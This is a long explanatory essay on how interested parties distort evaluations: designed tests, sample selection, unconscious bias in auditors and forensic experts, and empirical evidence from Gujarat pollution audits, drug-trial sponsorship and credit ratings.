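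Suppose a manufacturer offers 100 heater models, of which 30 are good and 70 are bad, and nobody yet knows which are which. Buyers will take a model only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without a test, they would buy none, and with a perfect test, they would buy the 30 good ones. The manufacturer instead chooses a test that passes all 30 good models and 30 of the bad ones. Half of the 60 models that pass are good, so buyers are just willing to buy all 60.

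The test works because the manufacturer gains nothing from convincing buyers more than it has to. A perfect test would make buyers certain that a passing model is good, but they would buy at even odds. The manufacturer therefore passes as many bad models as it can without driving buyers away. It never wants a good model to fail, because each good model that passes allows it to pass a bad one too. Buyers who understand the test still have beliefs that are right on average. The sixty models that pass each have a 50% chance of being good and the forty that fail have none, which averages out to the 30% buyers started with. Rational beliefs must preserve that average, but the manufacturer can still design the test to shape them in its favor.

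The manufacturer gains less when buyers are more demanding. If they insisted on a 75% chance that a model was good, the manufacturer could let through only 10 bad models and would sell 40. If at least half of all models were good, buyers would take them untested and the manufacturer would do best to order no informative test.

A real manufacturer can seldom design a test so precisely, but it may be able to choose the room temperature, how long the heater runs, and whether a curtain hangs beside it. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the example of a drug company that chooses which animal tests to perform first. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies, which can limit the precision of the health studies they commission, even if suppressing the results would be costly.

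A manufacturer can also mislead buyers through its choice of comparator, the product its heater is tested against. Suppose the heater's casing reaches 70 degrees, and those of five rivals reach 60, 65, 68, 72 and 80. The manufacturer orders a comparison with the hottest rival and truthfully advertises a casing ten degrees cooler than a competitor's. A buyer who knows that the manufacturer chose from five rivals can avoid being impressed, but without the other temperatures she can't work out how the heater compares with the remaining four.

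### Choosing when to stop

A manufacturer that can't choose the test may still be able to choose when to stop repeating it. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite a 2007 paper by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo about someone who controls the flow of public information by deciding when to end a sequence of equally reliable signals.

Suppose each test of the same 100 models gives the correct verdict 70% of the time. The manufacturer tests each model in public and stops as soon as favourable verdicts outnumber unfavourable ones by one. A good model is certain to reach that target eventually. A bad model reaches it with probability 3/7, and otherwise falls further and further behind. If tests cost nothing, 30 good models and 30 bad ones therefore reach the target, just as they did with the specially designed test. One extra favourable verdict raises the odds that a model is good from 3:7 to 1:1.

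Buyers need to see every verdict, including those from earlier tests. They don't also need to know why the manufacturer stopped testing, because the balance of verdicts contains all the information. If the manufacturer could repeat tests in private and show only the last one, every bad model would eventually produce a favourable verdict, and buyers who thought it was the only test would buy all 100 models.

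### Choosing the sample

The manufacturer can also choose which heaters the laboratory tests. It might take five from the production line, measure them in its own workshop, and send the best one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that a reader who knows the size of the original pool can, surprisingly, learn more from observations selected this way than from the same number chosen at random.

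A reader who knows that she is looking at the best of five scores can subtract the average excess over the true score. How far off she is likely to be after that depends on how widely the best score varies around its own average. The table gives illustrative figures for a heater with a true score of 50, when single scores have a standard deviation of 10.

| Shape of the variation | Average of the best of five | Standard deviation of the best of five |
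|---|---|---|
| Normal | 61.6 | 6.7 |
| Gumbel, with a longer upper tail | 62.5 | 10.0 |
| Exponential, with a longer upper tail still | 62.8 | 12.1 |

With normal variation, very high scores are rare, so the best scores bunch together, and a reader who knows a score was selected learns more from it than from a random one. If the variation is exponential, selection picks out the occasional extremely high scores, and the reader learns less. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe extreme values, falls exactly between the two. Selection shifts it upwards without changing its shape, so the reader learns as much from a selected score as from a random one.

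This result is sometimes a reason to let the interested party choose. If a buyer can afford only one laboratory test, and workshop measurements cost the manufacturer little, she may prefer to test the best heater of five rather than a random one. An examiner may also learn more about candidates by letting them choose which questions to answer. But the result compares the best score with a single random score, and the buyer would usually prefer to see all five. With normal variation, the average of the five has a standard deviation of only 4.5.

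The rule for choosing which score to publish also matters. Suppose each manufacturer keeps testing until a score exceeds 60 and then publishes that score. Statisticians call this truncation, because the reader never sees the lower part of the distribution. Di Tillio and colleagues show that truncation harms the reader when the scores vary normally, even though picking the best of a known number of scores helps her. With a standard deviation of 10, the published score will average 65.3 for a heater whose true score is 50, and 63.7 for one whose true score is 40. The ten-point difference in quality shrinks to less than two points, and the reader can't restore it by subtracting a constant.

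Di Tillio and colleagues also apply their model to medical trials in which a researcher subverts the random assignment of patients, for example by giving a new treatment to the healthiest ones. Readers who assume the assignment was random will credit the treatment with good health that the patients already had. Those who know about the selection can allow for it, although they may learn more or less than they would have from a randomised trial.

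### The harm of selection and the harm of hiding it

These examples involve two harms. Selection can deprive buyers of information, and hiding the selection also makes them misread the information they do get. The two harms can be measured separately using the 100 heater models, again with illustrative figures.

| What buyers rely on | Models sold | Bad models sold | Models on which buyers decide correctly |
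|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The manufacturer's chosen test, which they understand | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| A test that passes everything, which they believe is perfect | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Buyers who understand the manufacturer's test make the right decision on 70 models, the same number as with no test, so the manufacturer gets the whole benefit of testing. In the last row, concealment leads buyers to make 40 fewer correct decisions. Kamenica (2019) restricts Bayesian persuasion to people who understand how the information they receive was produced, so it describes only the first, milder harm.

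In an earlier version of their paper, from 2018, Di Tillio and colleagues also analyse selection that is uncertain or that readers don't expect. In practice, many buyers will suspect that a manufacturer has shopped for its score without knowing how often. Suppose half of all manufacturers order one test and the other half publish the best of five. Buyers who can't tell them apart might subtract the average excess, 5.8 points, from every score. A heater with a true score of 50 will look like a 55.8 if its maker shopped and a 44.2 if it did not. The correction is right on average, but it penalises the manufacturers who ordered one test and gives them a reason to order more.

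Manufacturers will sometimes disclose all their results without being required to. Suppose buyers know that each manufacturer has five verifiable scores and may publish as many as it likes. A manufacturer whose scores are all fairly good will publish all five. Buyers then assume that anyone who holds scores back has worse ones, which gives the next-best manufacturer a reason to publish, and so on until nearly everyone does. Economists call this unravelling. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly find that their conclusions don't change if the interested party can conceal results, provided that the reader knows which test the party chose and the party can't forge the result.

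The argument fails if buyers don't know that the other scores exist, because they won't be suspicious when those scores are missing. For this reason, major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial publicly before they enrol any patients. Registration makes the design harder to change later, and it makes results harder to hide because readers know which ones to expect. But the sponsor can still choose a flattering design in the first place.

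A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies required issuers to pay before the agency began its analysis. In Bolton and colleagues' model, payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, but the issuer can still keep a bad rating from being published. They would therefore also require agencies to publish every rating an issuer has paid for. Even that rule might not cover informal hints about the rating that an agency gives before it is hired.

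### Why honest laboratories are not enough

The bonuses and penalties that discourage a laboratory from taking bribes don't prevent a misleading best-of-five score, because all five laboratories were already telling the truth. A back-check would give the heater a score of 50 on average, so it would tend to reveal that the 61.6 on the box was too high. But the laboratory that produced the 61.6 could show an accurate record of its test. A regulator that fined the laboratory for the difference would be punishing it for the manufacturer's decision to publish only the highest score.

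A conscientious laboratory can describe its test conditions on the certificate, refuse contracts that let the client suppress its results, and decline to run tests it considers too easy, but it can't report tests it doesn't know about. Each of the five laboratories sees only its own score and can't tell whether the manufacturer will use it or how many other laboratories the manufacturer has approached.

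Shopping can also change which evaluators stay in business. Suppose one laboratory believes heaters should be tested in open space, and another believes they should be tested near a curtain, where they often stand at home. The first laboratory's scores are five points higher on average. Once manufacturers notice, they will send their heaters to the first laboratory, and the second will have to change its method or lose the work. After a few years, most certificates may come from laboratories with lenient methods, even though the people running them believe in those methods and have never altered a reading.

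## Bias the evaluator does not notice

A laboratory can favour its clients even if it takes no bribes and no manufacturer shops around. Suppose a heater has a brown mark on its casing after a test. The mark could be scorching, in which case the heater fails, or harmless residue from the packaging. Through motivated judgement, a technician who wants the heater to pass may sincerely conclude that it is residue.

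After Enron collapsed, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argued that the real problem in auditing was unconscious bias rather than fraud. Economic models of bribery assume that an evaluator knows what she has found and decides whether to report it. If the paper is right, an honest and careful auditor can still get the answer wrong in her client's favour, and the remedies for bribery may not prevent such errors.

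### How a careful auditor goes wrong

Their argument starts from the ambiguity of the evidence. Accountants have to judge when a sale counts as revenue, whether a cost is an expense or an investment, and how many customers will fail to pay. Strategic Finance's *What Do People Actually Do?* gives these examples in its summary of the argument and adds that some other accounting decisions leave no room for judgement.

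The auditor is also attached to one side. Companies choose their auditors and can dismiss them, and Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite evidence that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. The auditor knows the client's managers personally, but not the investors who might lose money. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues also describe research in which people with only a superficial connection to one side interpreted ambiguous information in its favour, so even a weak attachment may be enough to bias an auditor's judgment.

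The auditor's task makes it easy to go along with the client, because the client draws up the accounts and the auditor only has to accept or reject them. Diekmann and colleagues found in 1997 that people are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. An auditor may therefore accept a flattering figure that they would not have chosen themselves.

This kind of bias doesn't feel like bias to the evaluator. People look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want, and they are more critical of opposing evidence they can't ignore. Suppose a heater test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, for good and bad heaters alike. A technician who hopes for passes accepts every pass but repeats each failed test once and uses the second result. This lowers the chance that a good heater fails from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance that a bad one passes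 from 10% to 19%. She has recorded every reading correctly and would probably describe the repeat tests as extra care.

Small concessions can also lead to larger ones. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues imagine an auditor who accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. The next year the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor accepts that too, because objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third year she approves accounts that clearly break the rules, and by the fourth she is helping the client hide the earlier violations. They offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. If it is right, some deliberate collusion begins as unnoticed bias.

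### The same file, scored for opposite sides

The simplest way to test for motivated judgement is to give people the same evidence but assign them to different sides. In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did this with a legal dispute, and each side read the shared information in its own favour. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues take this and similar studies to mean that the bias enters as people absorb the information. If so, someone who reads a file as one side's representative can't recover a neutral view of it later just by deciding to be fair.

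The people in that dispute were openly partisan, but an evaluator is supposed to be neutral, so expert witnesses are a closer comparison. In American criminal cases, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist to judge how dangerous an offender is. Opposing experts often score the same offender differently on the same scale, in the direction that helps the side that hired them. But lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, so actual cases can't show whether being hired changes an expert's judgment.

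In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by deceiving the experts. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. They assigned the sides at random, and all the experts scored the same four files (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014, *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*).

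The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, this means about 80% of the prosecution's experts would rate an offender as more dangerous than the average defence expert did. According to a summary by Palo Alto University, the effect was stronger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which relies on the expert's clinical impressions, than on a more structured scale for predicting sexual reoffending. This fits the claim that bias occurs only when there is ambiguity.

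Random assignment rules out the lawyers' choice of expert as the explanation, but some experts, who thought the case was real, may have knowingly adjusted their scores to please a lawyer who might hire them again. Their comments afterwards suggest that they didn't do this deliberately. Murrie and Boccaccini found that many knew about the effect in general but didn't see it in themselves. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that many still thought they were unaffected after the researchers sent them their scores to compare. However, an expert who had adjusted her scores on purpose would be unlikely to admit it.

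The experiment also doesn't show that selection is unimportant. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who worked in places with the death penalty. Most would take death penalty cases from anyone, but 18 would work only for the defence, and these 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the rest. None would work only for the prosecution. A real expert may therefore lean towards one side before it hires her, and lean further afterwards.

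Later studies have produced mixed results. In an experiment by McAuliff and Arter, 100 experts reviewed a police interview with a child. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports that the experts favoured the side that hired them when the police had asked few suggestive questions, but not when the interview was plainly suggestive.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's allegation for the defence, the victim's side or the court. The three groups' final credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's statement than those working for the victim's side did. They also describe two earlier experiments by another team, which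 failed to create any allegiance in one of them. Being hired by one side seems to affect how experts weigh evidence more reliably than it affects their conclusions.

### A private estimate

To tell unnoticed bias from deliberate slanting, researchers need to know what an evaluator believes when nobody is paying her to favour a side. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to find this out by asking people for a public estimate and a private one.

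In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each of them. All four read the same description of a company that the buyer might acquire. Each adviser first gave their client a valuation, which both the buyer and the seller saw. Each adviser then gave the experimenter a second valuation that nobody else would see, with instructions to make it as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at 14 million dollars, and advisers earned an extra 3 dollars if their private valuation came within 3 million dollars of that figure.

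An adviser who had knowingly exaggerated in public could now earn money by telling the truth. Even so, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The researchers also asked the advisers how much their role had shifted these private estimates. If the answers had been accurate, the two groups would have been about $1 million apart instead of nearly $8 million. A second experiment with another 112 people gave similar results.

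| Average figures in millions of dollars | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimate of sellers' advisers | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| Private estimate of buyers' advisers | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Gap between them | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gap implied by the advisers' own account of their bias | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The advisers knew they had some bias, so the claim that evaluators are unaware of theirs is slightly too strong. On a scale from 0 to 10, those in the first experiment rated the influence of their role at 4.6 on average. But they underestimated the bias or couldn't correct for it. The advisers also overestimated their own accuracy. In the second experiment, 57% bet that their estimate was within 1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were that close.

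The type of payment mattered less than the researchers expected. In the first experiment, some advisers received a flat fee of 9 dollars, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some could get a bonus of up to 10 dollars, which the client decided afterwards. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates, and even the advisers on a flat fee favoured their own side. In the second experiment everyone received a flat fee, and it made no significant difference whether advisers had chatted with their clients, only sat beside them or never met them. Taking a side seems to have been enough to bias the estimates. However, each combination of role and payment in the first experiment had only about nine advisers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money, and the sums were tiny compared with an audit fee.

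The private estimates don't prove that the advisers had been sincere. Each adviser had already given her client a valuation, and may have wanted to be consistent with it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman accept this possibility, but point out that working professionals would feel the same pressure. The bias may also have come from memory rather than motive, if one side's arguments were still fresh in the advisers' minds. The difference hardly matters to someone relying on the report, because in both cases the evaluator can't remove the bias when she tries. A more serious doubt is whether 3 dollars was enough to make the advisers try hard.

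### Professional auditors

Most of these advisers were young people recruited through advertisements in newspapers and on university campuses. Auditors have training, a professional code and a licence they could lose, so Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also tested 139 of them from one of the four largest American accounting firms. These auditors had five years' experience on average. Each read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half imagined that they were working for an outside investor.

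The auditors approved the company's own accounting in 29% of cases when they were working for the company and in 21% when they were working for the investor. Age and experience made no difference. The effect is fairly small, but so was the manipulation, since the auditors never met a client and had nothing to gain. They also had reason to be on guard, because the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently joined the firm from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

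This study gives only limited support to the theory. Nobody asked the auditors for a private judgement or paid them to be accurate, so they may have been playing a role. An auditor advising an investor might also think it right to be more cautious. One result counts against the idea that approving is easier than dissenting. Half of the auditors had to work out the correct figure before they saw the company's version. That should have made them less willing to accept a flattering figure, but the order of the questions had no significant effect.

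Other research shows that pressure from a client can make auditors either more lenient or stricter. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) reviews this research before testing AI models under similar pressures. Client pressure usually led auditors to ask for smaller corrections to the accounts, and auditors who felt closer to the client also asked for smaller ones. But excessive pressure led some to ask for larger corrections. The researchers who found this attribute it to a limit on how far people can bend the evidence while still seeming reasonable. In other studies, auditors became more sceptical when a client tried to intimidate them, and career concerns made auditors more conservative when judging important clients.

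These results are compatible with the theory of unnoticed bias and may support it. An auditor who is threatened knows that the client wants something, so she has a reason to check her own judgement, but she gets no such warning when the client is friendly. On this view, a manufacturer that wants its heaters to pass should be pleasant to the technician and never mention the result.

But reputation could explain the strictness equally well. An important client is often a large company, and approving its false accounts could ruin an auditor's career. She can see that risk without noticing any bias in herself. The evidence Wang reviews doesn't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't support the blanket claim that auditors give way to whoever pays them.

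Pressure can also come from inside the firm. Wang describes an experiment in which auditors were more willing to sign off on a materially wrong figure after a superior told them to, while pressure from colleagues of equal rank had no significant effect. A client that can't influence a junior auditor may therefore still get what it wants by persuading the partner in charge.

### What penalties can deter

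In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, their evidence to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Bazerman and Loewenstein argued that attempts to deter this bias are "doomed to failure" because it is unintentional. They told the regulator to remove the conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training and stronger sanctions.

In the earlier bribery example, a laboratory that knowingly hid a failure expected to lose 50 in penalties because of occasional back-checks. Suppose instead that the technician has persuaded herself that the brown mark is residue, and puts the chance of a real fault at 4%. She expects to lose only 4% of that 50, or 2, even though the heater is just as dangerous. If the penalty applies only to deliberate fraud, she correctly expects to lose nothing.

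Even an auditor who suspects that something is wrong may not much fear the penalty for a false report. That penalty is uncertain and probably years away, whereas a critical report will upset the client immediately. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues add that people tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a certain one.

Penalties for wrong results are more promising than penalties for bad intentions. A laboratory that keeps failing back-checks can see that its errors favour its clients, even though its technicians can't see their own bias. If it is penalised heavily for those errors, it has a reason to limit repeat tests or hide the manufacturer's name from its technicians. The size of the penalty then affects how the laboratory works, even if no technician thinks about the penalty while judging a result. Bazerman and Loewenstein's argument is convincing about individual fraud prosecutions,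 but it doesn't rule out this kind of deterrence.

They have better evidence for their doubts about training and good intentions. The advisers in the private-estimate experiments failed to be impartial even though they were instructed and paid a small amount to be. Otzipka and Volbert taught half of their participants to compare several explanations of the case systematically in a table, and found no significant improvement. In an earlier experiment they describe, telling people to consider the evidence on both sides didn't help either. Yet according to the surveys reviewed in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic experts name willpower and introspection as remedies for bias, and see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

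Accountability is the expectation that one will have to justify a judgement to someone else. Experiments suggest that its effect depends on who that person is. People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their judgement towards it and look for reasons to agree. Buchman, Tetlock and Reed found in 1996 that auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm. People think more self-critically when they must answer to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't guess.

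An auditor who knows before she decides that she will face such questions has a reason to look for weaknesses in her own case. If they come up only after she has signed the accounts, she has a reason to defend them instead. A lawsuit years later cannot improve the original judgement, and the prospect of one may be too remote to influence it much.

This conclusion is more hopeful than the one Bazerman, who is also one of Moore and Tetlock's co-authors, had offered the regulator. They still warn that no form of accountability reliably removes the bias. Accountability can even have side effects. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring, and handing a loan to a different decision-maker, made commercial bankers less likely to persist with bad lending decisions. But some bankers resisted recording that a borrower had become riskier, because that would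 involve the bank's monitors, and then became more committed to that borrower.

Arthur Andersen had a version of the recommended safeguard. Its Professional Standards Group existed to hold the firm's auditors to high standards of accuracy and independence, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations about the Enron accounts. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues therefore want regulators and the law to protect such groups from the partners whose clients they question.

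## How large the distortion is in practice

Bribery, selection and unnoticed bias can all make a report too favourable. Researchers have tried to measure the size of this distortion in pollution audits, drug trials and credit ratings. In each case they had to separate the effect of the payment from other differences between paid and unpaid evaluations.

### Why the raw gap misleads

Suppose a drug company pays only for trials of drugs that have a 60% chance of working, while universities test drugs that have a 45% chance. Even if every trial is honest and gets the right answer, the company's trials will be favourable a third more often than the universities'. The gap comes from what the company chose to test, so a reader would be wrong to discount its results.

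The distortion is also hard to measure in credit ratings. In the sample studied in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (2011), firms that had dealt with their rating agency for 11 years had an average rating about half a letter better than firms that had dealt with theirs for one year. Agencies may be lenient with old clients, but the gap could also arise because weak firms often don't survive for 11 years. It is also hard to check whether leniency earns agencies more money, because they generally keep their fees secret, according to *Do Rating Agencies Benefit*.

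A raw gap can also understate the distortion, because evaluators whom the interested party doesn't pay may have their own reasons to exaggerate. A review of animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, found higher estimates of efficacy in studies without industry sponsorship (*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*). University scientists need striking results to get published, whereas a company deciding whether to pay for human trials may want to know the truth. Yet the industry-sponsored studies more often drew conclusions that favoured the statin (18 of 19, compared with 21 of the 28 other studies).

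The most useful studies keep the thing being evaluated the same. They measure one chimney twice, compare the same two drugs in trials with different sponsors, or follow two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after one agency changes whom it charges.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the plant's chimneys and drains, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

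Under the court's safeguards, an audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

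Working with the regulator, the researchers moved 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new system for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the first year, auditors faced no specified penalty for failing a back-check. In the second, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

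The other 240 plants stayed in the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
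| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. The auditors' reports also clustered just below the limit. The back-checks showed no such cluster, so it can't be explained by plants saving money by cleaning up only as much as the law requires, or by a regulator under industry influence setting the limit at a level that most plants already met.

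The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Some of the invented figures therefore made plants look dirtier than they were. The old system hid the cleanest plants as well as the worst polluters.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and these firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors.

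This suggests the auditors had known how to measure accurately all along. It also counts against unnoticed bias as the main cause, since instrument readings leave less room for interpretation than company accounts, and many of the readings were probably never taken. But random assignment also weakened the auditors' ties to the plants, so the experiment can't rule out that some unnoticed bias disappeared along with the invented figures.

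About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement pattern explains this fairly well. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the excess was less than half the limit. The 0.21 estimate is uncertain because a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

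### What the experiment can credit

The experiment shows that random assignment, the fixed fee and the back-checks worked as a package, but not how much each contributed, because every plant in the new system received all three. Duflo and colleagues argue that the three measures depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have gained from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

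The accuracy bonus began a year later, so there is separate, though weaker, evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as the bonus started. The natural explanation is that auditors became more truthful, but anything else that changed for those plants then could also have caused the rise. Back-checks may also have improved accuracy, since auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their plants.

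Higher income alone can't explain the results, because an audit firm that worked under both systems had the extra money in both. The researchers also doubt that a higher fee would have achieved much without monitoring.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for one of the study's funders, gives early results from a related experiment that roughly doubled the regulator's inspections, from two to four per plant each year. Plants received more citations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that honest audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

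### Drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combines 75 papers that compare industry-sponsored medical studies with others. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers cover more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies had found that the product worked, nearly 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would have done so. The evidence on side effects is much weaker, since only four papers compared them and their combined result is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

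Poor methods don't explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients or followed them up, and the industry-sponsored studies were better at keeping people unaware of which treatment a patient was receiving. However, the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed less often with their results. A careful reader can avoid that distortion by reading the tables instead of the conclusions.

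The review concludes that there is an industry bias that standard checks of study quality can't explain. But a comparison of different drugs can't establish this, because companies may simply sponsor better drugs. More recent figures have a similar weakness. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of those funded jointly by industry and others. Companies may prefer to share the cost of riskier trials, which could also explain the gap.

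*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Oostrom compared drugs' results with and without their manufacturers' involvement across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's measured advantage over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in a trial without one, was 0.17 standard deviations greater when its manufacturer was involved. That increase is about half the average advantage of 0.35 standard deviations. The manufacturer's involvement also made a drug 28 percentage points more likely to rank as the most effective in its trial.

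She also found that companies do fund more effective drugs and test them against weaker rivals. Both habits widen the raw gap, but neither affects her comparison. The effect of sponsorship was 83% of the average advantage when she compared only industry-funded trials, in which different companies may have opposite interests in the same pair of drugs. It was 39% for pairs that also included trials without industry funding.

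Nobody assigned sponsors at random, so the trials may still differ in other ways. Manufacturers tend to test a drug early in its life, and a drug may look unusually good in the trials that win it approval. Adjusting for the time since approval reduces the effect from 0.17 to 0.14. The effect for antipsychotics alone is not statistically significant.

Trial design explains little of the effect, as far as Oostrom could tell. Sponsored trials were similar to the others in length, dosage and severity of the patients' illness, and the features she could observe accounted for only about 4% of the effect. That estimate is imprecise, and companies may have chosen favourable conditions that nobody recorded.

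Selective publication mattered more. A good result raised the chance of publication much more for a sponsor's drug than for a drug whose maker was not involved. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, but many more were probably missing. Only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in her data, so she assumed that each visible trial might represent about four.

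| Assumption about unpublished trials | Reduction in the effect of sponsorship |
|---|---|
| Only the 77 she found exist | 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four trials | About 50% |
| Every trial in her data, published or not, stands for four | About 90% |

The 90% figure is her own rough calculation, which assumes that the missing trials resemble the 77 she found. Those 77 came from sources such as regulators, registries and company files, and may not be typical. But if the figure is roughly right, most of the distortion in this field comes from selection among true reports. Consistent with this, the effect shrank after 2005, when leading journals began to require advance registration, although other transparency rules and habits were changing at the same time.

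### Credit ratings

Credit ratings let researchers study the same evaluator under two different payers. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after S&P switched to charging issuers.

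When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain the rise, because it would also have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

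Ratings can be higher without being less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that issuers tell an agency more about their business when they pay it. He found that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits, and that agencies paid by issuers came to predict defaults more accurately and earlier than agencies paid by investors.

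Both findings may be correct. Jiang and colleagues show that changing the payer changed the ratings. Judging whether the ratings got worse requires checking which companies later defaulted, and Bonsall's evidence suggests they did not get worse. S&P's earlier ratings are also an imperfect standard of accuracy. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports a belief that charging investors aligns an agency's incentives better, but an investor about to buy a bond gains from a harsh rating that lowers its price.

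The case against the agencies is stronger for collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, many of which failed in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds sold to investors in slices called tranches. Investors in the safest tranche are paid first, and that tranche can get the top rating, AAA. The seller wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because investors accept a lower return on anything with that rating.

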